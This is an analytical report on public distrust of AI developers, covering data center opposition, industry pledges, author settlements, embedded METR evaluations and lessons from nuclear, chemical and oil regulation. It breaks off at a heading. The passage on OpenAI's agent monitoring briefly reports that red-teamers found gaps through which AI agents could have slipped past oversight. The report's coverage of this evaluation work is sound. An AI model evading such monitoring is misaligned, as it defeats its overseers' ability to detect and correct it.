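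After the election, shares in several data center operators fell 2 to 4 percent before the market opened on Wednesday, November 4, according to Reuters' *AI data center stocks dip, renewables surge after Democrat sweep* (2026). On Thursday the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, and the seven largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value. The Nasdaq regained about 1 percent on Friday.

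Mollman attributes the fall to fears that Democrats would slow the building of data centers. Those fears probably contributed, but the worst losses came on Thursday, and the results in Texas and Ohio were known by Wednesday. The Dow Jones index, which covers many industries, also fell 3.4 percent on Thursday. Analysts quoted by Reuters doubted that any law could seriously stall construction, and investors were already worried about high spending and uncertain returns.

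Higher interest rates can have the same effect with no change in public opinion. A profit expected in ten years is worth about 9 percent less today if investors discount it at 9 percent a year instead of 8. AI companies are especially exposed because so much of their expected profit is far in the future.

Pandey reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly a quarter of its market value within about two weeks, but links the fall to a scandal around its chief executive, who resigned. Anthropic's projected value for its public share sale was about $600 billion below what investors had imagined a few months earlier, which Pandey lists alongside doubts about whether AI spending will pay off. Distrust may have contributed, since investors who expect tougher rules will expect lower profits, but the reports don't show how much.

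### Has distrust slowed the training of frontier models?

So far, distrust has mainly constrained where and how quickly companies can build data centers. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power, so a large enough shortage of sites would eventually limit training. But neither the cancellation counts nor the market reports show a developer abandoning or postponing a training run because of public opposition. The data center for OpenAI in Saline went ahead after the township refused it.

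Developers can also protect training by moving a project to a community more willing to host it, and Harwood and southeastern Wyoming suggest that such communities exist. A developer short of computing power can shift chips from serving customers to training. The public would then notice higher prices or slower service before development slowed.

Developers will find it harder to move data center projects elsewhere if many places refuse them at once. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that state and local governments from Alaska to Florida were restricting data centers before developers had proposed specific projects. If several large states paused construction for years, local opposition could limit the country's total computing power and therefore the training of new models.

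Even then, the limit would depend on grievances that have little to do with the models developers train. In the TrueDot survey, 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, compared with 15 percent who named harms from AI. A developer that paid for its own power and kept its neighbors' bills from rising could remove much of the opposition without changing its models.

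## What AI developers have conceded, and whether opinion moved

Since early 2025, AI developers have promised to pay for their own electricity, compensated some authors and let outside evaluators into their offices. Outsiders can enforce only a few of these concessions, mainly those backed by a court, a utility regulator or a law. There is no good evidence that any of the concessions improved public opinion, and voters were still hostile to data centers eight months after the largest companies signed a pledge to protect household electricity bills.

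### Power, water and jobs

In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promised American communities that it would keep its data centers from raising residents' electricity prices, use less water and replace more than it takes, create local jobs, pay full property taxes, and fund AI training and nonprofits. The promises cover data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, not those it rents from other companies.

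Microsoft said that asking the public to help pay for AI's electricity was unfair when technology companies were so profitable, and also "politically unrealistic". Its president, Brad Smith, told GeekWire that "the industry is going to need to set a higher bar for itself."

The promise to cover electricity costs is the one regulators can most easily turn into a rule. A utility that builds a power line for a data center normally recovers the cost through rates that a state commission approves, and some of that cost can end up on household bills. Microsoft said it would ask utilities and commissions to charge it enough to prevent this. In Wisconsin it supported a separate rate that would make "very large customers" pay the full cost of serving them. Once a commission approves such a rate, the company has to pay it even if its managers change their minds, whereas residents have no comparable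 way to enforce a pledge.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026. They committed to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their facilities need, according to a July press release from the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator. Anthropic wasn't among the signatories, but it had made a similar promise in February. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Fox News that AI infrastructure "should benefit the communities that make it possible".

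Trump's ratepayer pledge isn't binding. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* reports that 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors, all Republicans, joined in July. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that energy experts questioned whether the pledge would do much for consumers, and critics called it a photo opportunity.

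One reason for doubt is that a company could keep the pledge by buying power and still raise its neighbors' bills. Suppose each household uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, at a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. A data center buys power from existing plants, and the extra demand raises the price to $55. Each household now pays $50 more a year, even though the data center has paid for all the power it used. If the company had built enough new power plants to match the data center's demand, the price might not have risen.

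Households can also lose money if a utility builds for a data center that never opens. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) describes a separate intervention in PJM, the power market for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The administration said it would make data center builders there pay for the associated power and infrastructure whether or not they use it. If regulators carry this out, it will protect households better than a voluntary pledge.

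Microsoft's main target for water is a 40 percent improvement in "water-use intensity" by 2030. This is a ratio, so total use can rise even if the company meets the target. If water use per unit of computing falls by 40 percent and computing doubles, total use rises by 20 percent. Microsoft's promise to replace more water than it withdraws, in the same water district, is stricter. But some of the replacement comes from restored wetlands, which may do little for a town's supply during a dry summer. Microsoft also promised to publish water use for each of its American data center regions so that residents could check it.

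Some of the projects it describes addressed the physical cause of the problem. In Quincy, a farming town in a dry part of Washington State, Microsoft and the city built a plant that treats and recirculates cooling water, so the data centers there don't depend on local groundwater. Near Leesburg, Virginia, Microsoft was paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements.

Jobs are a weaker offer, since data centers take many people to build but few to run. Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 skilled workers were building its data centers in Washington State, and expected 650 employees and contractors to work in the finished ones by the end of 2027. It agreed to work with a group of building trades unions to train residents, but did not set a minimum share of jobs for local people.

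Microsoft promised not to ask towns for lower property tax rates. Its best example is again Quincy, where the poverty rate fell from 29.4 percent in 2013 to 13.1 percent in 2023. County property tax revenue also tripled over two decades. Data centers probably contributed to both, but poverty fell nationally over the same years, and Microsoft didn't compare Quincy with similar towns that had no data centers. The poverty comparison also starts five years after Microsoft opened its first data center in Quincy in 2008.

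Microsoft had hoped to carry out these promises in the first half of 2026. In April, *Building AI infrastructure the Community-First way in Canada* (Microsoft, 2026) extended the plan abroad. A May handout (Microsoft, 2026) cites a municipal water tower in Iowa that the company helped fund. Many of the handout's examples, including those from Quincy, are older than the pledge, so they show that Microsoft can deliver such things but not that the pledge changed what it does.

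### Paying for books and articles

The largest payment to people who say an AI developer took their work came from a lawsuit. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of millions of pirated ones. Anthropic settled with authors and publishers that September for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees, which authors often have to share with their publishers.

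A court can enforce this agreement, which also requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files. It does not require the company to retrain its models without the books, and it does not permit future use of the books. Authors received compensation for copies Anthropic had already made, so they had no chance to refuse the copying, though they could leave the settlement and sue separately. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers did so in December 2025, suing Anthropic and five other companies and arguing that the settlement was far too small. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement, 50 times what the settlement paid.

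A license gives the owner of a work more control because the developer asks first. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year license to an AI company that news reports identified as Microsoft. HarperCollins would receive the same amount per book, and authors could decline. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year for its articles. Such deals mostly benefit large publishers, because a developer has little reason to negotiate with a novelist whose book is one of millions.

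The people in the weakest position are those whose posts and photographs are in the training data but who own nothing worth suing over. Settlements and licenses have done little for them.

### Funds and dividends

A public fund could pay everyone, regardless of what they own. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, in shares, into a fund that would distribute money and shares to every adult. A company worth $1 trillion would pay $25 billion, or just under $100 for each of about 260 million adults. He also proposed a tax on land. Anthropic included national wealth funds in a list of policy ideas in October 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI.

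These papers proposed government action and did not commit the companies to pay anything. A company could commit itself through a "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. This is a contract to give away a share of its profits above some very high level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far above any company's current profits, so signing would cost a developer little unless AI made it extraordinarily rich.

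OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, and it has promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, a bigger commitment than any policy paper. But the foundation's board decides who benefits, whereas Alaskans receive their oil dividend under a rule that applies equally to all.

### Frameworks, reports and scores

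By February 2025, many leading developers had published frontier safety policies, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of these policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Developers also publish reports on the abilities and safety tests of many new models.

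Companies can change the safety policies they write for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to loosen some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Some American states now require large developers to publish a safety framework, so part of this disclosure is no longer voluntary.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful check of earlier promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft, and reporting publicly on their capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

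The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged a little over half.

A zero meant that Wang and colleagues had found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence, and those with good security may have been reluctant to describe it. Some of the 16 companies barely develop models, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them. The scores are therefore a better measure of what the public could verify than of how the companies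 behaved. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway.

Two later ratings cover different things from the White House scores, so they don't show whether companies became better at keeping their White House commitments. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much developers disclose, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though its questions and the companies in it had changed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave no developer more than a C+ for safety. Its graders used judgment as well as published evidence, and the institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

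### When openness adds risk

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. OpenAI did so with two models in August 2025, and Meta and many Chinese developers have done it for years. Anyone can then run a model without depending on its developer, and test it without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, that METR ran without company involvement. METR's other evaluations depended on a partnership with the developer.

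The same freedom helps people with bad intentions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer usually can't see how people use the model, and it can't recall copied files, so a mistake is permanent. Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change as models improved. An open release may win over programmers and researchers while making other people less safe.

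Publishing dangerous findings raises a similar problem. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of how an AI agent could evade monitoring, is useful to anyone who wants to do the same. Information about training methods can help rivals build more capable systems sooner. But a company can also cite these risks to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether the risks are the real reason without seeing what it withheld. One solution is for trusted outsiders to read everything and publish their conclusions.

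### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic released on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun working this way. Its six members had company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR would publish its results, but Anthropic could require it to remove some sensitive information.

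METR's first large report under this arrangement appeared on November 5. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

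The evidence that METR could publish does not settle the question. METR's main estimate, from an index of benchmark scores, was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers would need the evidence METR could not publish to understand why it settled on a figure near two.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It could also state its highest-level conclusions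 about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Even with these limits, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have known. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. The private version was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below two and described a speed-up greater than two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July is low, but considers it plausible that the company had already passed the early-warning threshold in its own policy.

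METR had also criticized the previous risk report in May, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

OpenAI allowed a shorter review of the system it uses to monitor its AI agents for signs of acting against the company's intentions. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that the reviewers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

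Evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's internal agent monitoring and gave the company a 61-page report. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a shorter public account with some details redacted, followed in October. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. The review also left out changes that OpenAI was already making when the review began.

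A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 also found weaknesses. METR (2026) reported that some had since been fixed and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on one of its models. Anthropic received the full 26-page report on the exercise, and only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version. Neither company made the full findings of this kind of test public, and there is a good security reason for that.

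### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on evaluation fees. It does depend on access, which a company can withdraw, and on staff feeling free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and one of them reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

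METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR needs good working relationships with developers and that this affected how it designed its pilot assessment. METR let companies leave silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't know what a less accommodating evaluator would have written.

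Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties, and also disclosed that it shares a research center with some developers' staff. Gyges thinks auditor independence rules would probably disqualify METR if it were an accounting firm. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

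Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. METR owns no shares in Anthropic and is mostly independent of it. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, is a less obvious fit because it helps clients adopt Anthropic's models under a business partnership.

Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, so METR seems to be a weak check on power. But it also seems to be a useful source of information. Its reviews in May and November contradicted parts of the company's account, which an organization that existed only to reassure people would have avoided.

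Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators of frontier AI have to rely much more on judgment than accountants, who can compare a company's books with established rules. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can dispute that judgment and develop better standards. Anthropic's redactions prevented this, even though METR could publish its conclusions.

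### Private auditors with a government license

Ball proposes that a government authorize and oversee several private bodies to evaluate AI developers. A developer could volunteer for inspection by one of them. If that body found that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue it for damages. Ball expects a single central regulator to adapt too slowly, and wants several bodies to try different approaches and compete.

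The developer's choice would depend on how much it fears lawsuits. In simplified form, it gains by joining if:

p × D > C

Here p is the yearly chance that a court makes the developer pay for a customer's misuse, D is the damages, and C is the yearly cost of inspections and the changes inspectors require. If p is 2 percent and D is $5 billion, both invented figures, protection is worth $100 million a year, which could pay for serious safety work. If courts rarely hold developers responsible and p is 0.1 percent, protection is worth only $5 million a year, and a developer would join only if it had to change very little.

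The proposal therefore works best where victims have a good chance of winning in court, but those victims also lose the most when the law protects the developer. They would have to trust that inspections prevent more harm than the fear of lawsuits did. People who already feel that developers impose risks on them without asking could see this as another thing taken from them.

Competition between auditors also risks a race to the bottom. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, propose instead that governments license private regulators, set the results those regulators must achieve, and require AI companies to hire one. A careless developer could then not opt out of inspection,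 but it could still look for the most lenient regulator.

Neither plan gives the people at risk a direct say in choosing the inspectors. Their influence would come through the government that issues the licenses, and few Americans trust the government to regulate AI well.

### Set beside the mining cases

The successful concessions in mining and oil tended to give people some power to refuse, commit the company to a promise it could not easily drop, and change how the company worked. The table applies these three criteria to the main AI concessions.

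| Concession | Could the people affected refuse? | Who can hold the company to it? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's community pledge | Sometimes, through zoning | Utility commissions, for any rate they approve, but nobody for most of the rest | Yes in some towns, by Microsoft's account |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Sometimes, through zoning | Nobody | Not shown |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Not the copying, but they could reject the money and sue | The court | Yes, over pirated files |
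| Published safety frameworks | No | The company itself, and some states | More disclosure, with little evidence about anything else |
| METR's work at Anthropic | No | Nobody outside Anthropic | Some fixes and more disclosure |
| METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI | No | Nobody outside OpenAI | Fixes, by OpenAI's account |

The closest matches are local. Quincy's reuse plant resembles the new water source at the Quellaveco mine, since both address the water shortage people feared instead of only paying them for it. A special electricity rate for data centers resembles the blasting limits in Waihi, because a public authority can enforce either one against whoever owns the site.

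Concessions about the risks of the models themselves are less like those made in mining. At the Ekati mine, Indigenous bodies appointed four of the watchdog's seven directors, and the mining company could not end the agreement on its own. AI developers choose their own evaluators and decide what those evaluators may publish. The evaluator METR has better access to unpublished information than most outsiders get, but the people who might be harmed by a frontier model had no part in appointing it.

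### Is it public relations?

The companies' best argument is that these concessions require sacrifices. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion, Microsoft has asked regulators to charge it more, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders look for embarrassing flaws. Voluntary steps can also come sooner than laws. Companies have a selfish reason to keep their word if they believe, as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has argued, that the industry must earn "social permission" to use energy (quoted in Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes).

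Critics respond that companies promise things they would have done anyway or that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Gyges writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

The charge is strongest against the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which has no penalties and can be satisfied in ways that still raise bills. It is weak against the settlement with authors, which was expensive and came from a court case. The evaluators' access falls in between, because Anthropic can improve its reputation by granting it but also accepted the publication of findings that made its own August report look too confident.

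Most of these concessions are still weak because companies can go back on them when they become inconvenient. That matters more than a company's motive, and some of the weak concessions were probably sincere.

### Did opinion move?

No poll appears to have asked the same people about a developer before and after it made one of these concessions. The evidence comes from separate surveys, counts of blocked projects and one election, which can show a large change in opinion but not its cause.

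Trust in AI companies didn't rise noticeably. As many Americans lacked confidence in them in February 2026 as in 2024. The later survey came after the settlement with authors and Microsoft's pledge, but before the White House pledge and the METR reviews. Average net trust in AI brands rose during most of 2025, then lost part of that gain by April 2026.

Overall favorability toward AI improved slightly between September and early October 2026, soon after Amodei promised to admit evaluators. His promise probably wasn't the reason, since most Americans didn't know who he was and the poll ended before Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15. Nobody seems to have polled the public on METR's reports, which most people have probably never heard of.

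Opposition to data centers remained high after the March pledge. About two-thirds of adults opposed having one in their community that month, and about three-quarters of voters did in November's exit poll. The polls covered different groups, so opposition may not have grown, but neither they nor the local ballot measures show any sign that it fell.

The number of projects that opponents blocked or delayed fell between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the drop doesn't establish that the pledges worked. A different tracker recorded more cancellations in the third quarter than a year earlier, and neither count shows how many projects developers had proposed. Saline Township's settlement also didn't stop other Michigan towns from halting new data centers.

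The pledges could still have helped, if opposition would otherwise have grown faster. To estimate their effect, researchers would need a comparison:

effect = (change in acceptance where the promise applies) − (change in acceptance elsewhere)

Suppose acceptance falls from 40 to 35 percent in towns where large data centers pay a special electricity rate, and from 40 to 28 percent in similar towns without that rate. Acceptance fell in both groups, but the rate may have prevented a further drop of 7 points. This estimate would be wrong if acceptance would have changed differently in the two groups anyway, for example because regulators introduced the rate where people were already angriest.

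A national pledge leaves few places to compare, because the seven companies signed on the same day and build across the country. State electricity rates are easier to study, since commissions approve them at different times. Researchers could survey residents before and after each approval, and record permit refusals and the results of local votes. To judge whether a new rate could have changed opinions, they would need to ask whether residents had heard of it and whether their bills had risen.

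## What past industrial crises did to safety rules

Industrial disasters have improved safety most clearly where someone outside the company could check its work and punish carelessness. They have done less to restore public trust, and an industry can become safer while people still distrust it.

### Four predictions

One prediction is that a disaster makes new laws easier to pass, because voters are angry, legislators gain by acting, and companies are in a weak position to object.

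Companies may also police one another. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that companies in an industry share a reputation because outsiders can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one. They quote a nuclear executive's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

Suppose an industry has 22 companies, and an accident costs the company responsible $2 billion and each of the others $0.5 billion. A safety measure costs $50 million and lowers one company's chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. The measure is worth this much:

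to the company: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

to the industry: 0.01 × ($2 billion + 21 × $0.5 billion) = $125 million

The company would not pay for the measure by itself, but the other 21 have good reason to make it do so.

The same figures support a third prediction, that a crisis produces promises nobody enforces. A company can join a safety program, skip the $50 million measure and still benefit from the program's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad companies look alike.

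The last prediction is that companies will become defensive and secretive. Managers who expect lawsuits may share less information and try to protect the company's money from claims. Several of the predicted outcomes can follow the same disaster.

### Three Mile Island and inspection by rivals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected reactors when one at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down on March 28, 1979. A presidential commission investigated, and the NRC wrote many new rules. Also in 1979, the utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

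Every company with a license to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in a report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. An inspection team, which includes employees of other utilities, studies a plant's data and then evaluates its work on site. The team applies standards that cover 15 areas and often go beyond federal rules. It briefs the utility's chief executive, and the utility receives a written report and a numerical rating. INPO later checks whether the plant has fixed the problems the team found.

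INPO can't fine a utility or close a reactor, but a bad rating has consequences. Chief executives must attend meetings where they discuss one another's plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one large utility said he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but was less sure about his coal plants. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's shared insurer, and the results affect utilities' premiums.

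If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. It must also make sure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

Reactors ran about 60 percent of the time after the accident and more than 90 percent by 2010, Claims Journal reported. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell by almost 90 percent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). These figures measure reliability, which overlaps with safety but is only a rough guide to the chance of a meltdown.

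It's hard to know how much of this improvement came from INPO. All the utilities joined, so there are no nonmembers to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that a 1998 MIT study modeled INPO's effects and attributed a drop in unexpected shutdowns to it.

Pressure for safety has varied over time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress attacked tougher nuclear regulation in the 1990s. In 2026 the NRC's chair defended a plan to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. INPO's success could therefore become a reason to weaken the NRC, which helps make INPO effective, just as companies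 outside INPO start building reactors.

### Did the reaction do more harm than the accident?

Some supporters of nuclear power argue that the public's reaction to Three Mile Island was itself a disaster. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) says that the accident stopped the growth of America's reactor fleet and held back research. It estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions, 2.3 million premature deaths and $14 trillion in health costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* also blames the accident for canceled orders, and it blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rules for the soaring cost of reactors already under construction.

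Hultman and Koomey (2013) reply that nuclear power already faced serious economic and competitive obstacles before the Three Mile Island accident. They found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. Poberejsky and Gex start from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which utilities would probably have missed even without the accident.

But 60 percent of the cancellations came after the accident, which may have caused some of them. The reaction probably did some harm, but much less than estimated. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills many people, so a rule that makes reactors safer can still cause deaths if it leads utilities to burn more coal.

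### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. At the time, American chemical plants had few federal duties to plan for such a release or tell their neighbors about toxic emissions. A 1986 law made them report those emissions publicly. In 1990, Congress also required plants to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen, and write a prevention plan (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006).

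The American chemical industry's main trade association launched its own program, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to take part. The industry badly needed a better reputation. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of people who viewed it favorably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no minimum level of performance for companies. The code on pollution required continuing reductions in waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

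To find out whether members cut pollution faster than nonmembers, King and Lenox used the emissions reports of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. A pound of a chemical whose spills companies had to report from one pound upward counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then calculated:

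excess emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for a plant of that size and type

A company improved if its average excess fell from one year to the next. The basic comparison, in simplified form, was:

improvement = δ × membership + effects of size, earlier emissions and other traits + error

In the first version of the analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second version, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was too small to tell apart from chance. That version was a weak test because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Overall, there was no evidence that the program helped, and some evidence that members did worse.

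Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half across the industry. An association that published only its members' emissions could easily have credited Responsible Care with a decline that was also happening at firms outside the association.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox had relied on poor data about plants' output and had not properly accounted for companies' reasons for joining. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted membership partly from pressures on a company's other plants. They also found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of their analysis, members' pollution relative to plant size rose 7 to 9 percent compared with similar plants.

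The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar nonmembers gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. *Irresponsible Care*, a report by the campaign group PIRG, found no decline in accidents at members' facilities between 1990 and 2003, but did not compare them with nonmembers.

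Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbors. Member companies could benefit from advice on preventing explosions even if nobody enforced the codes.

The program made third-party certification mandatory in 2005, but this doesn't seem to have reduced accidents much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect at 1,136 facilities. Audits may change little if companies face no serious consequences for failing them.

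### The Exxon Valdez and double hulls

Before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, single-hull tankers carried oil to and from American ports, according to Blank Rome's *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*. These ships had only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have a second hull inside the first, so that a rock could tear the outer hull without releasing oil.

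The act gave existing ships more time, phasing out single hulls from 1995 and barring most large single-hull tankers from American waters after 2010. Ships with a double bottom or double sides could continue until 2015. The act also raised shipowners' liability for spills, let states impose unlimited liability, and required companies to plan how they would respond to a spill.

The year after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90) passed, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that shipowners were looking for ways to shield themselves from liability, and that industry officials thought some of these could make spills more likely. Smaller operators feared that the cost of double hulls would put them out of business. But 25 years later, spills had dropped sharply and operators had embraced the law, according to WorkBoat's *Shipper support was key to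 OPA 90's success*.

The act doesn't explain all of the decline in large tanker spills. By the tanker industry's count, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell worldwide from about 25 a year in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, before the act passed, then to about 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) lists other changes that may have helped, including port inspections, audits by the companies that charter tankers, and the act's own liability rules. Still, inspectors can easily check for a double hull, and shipowners can't quietly remove it when public attention fades.

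### Deepwater Horizon and the divided regulator

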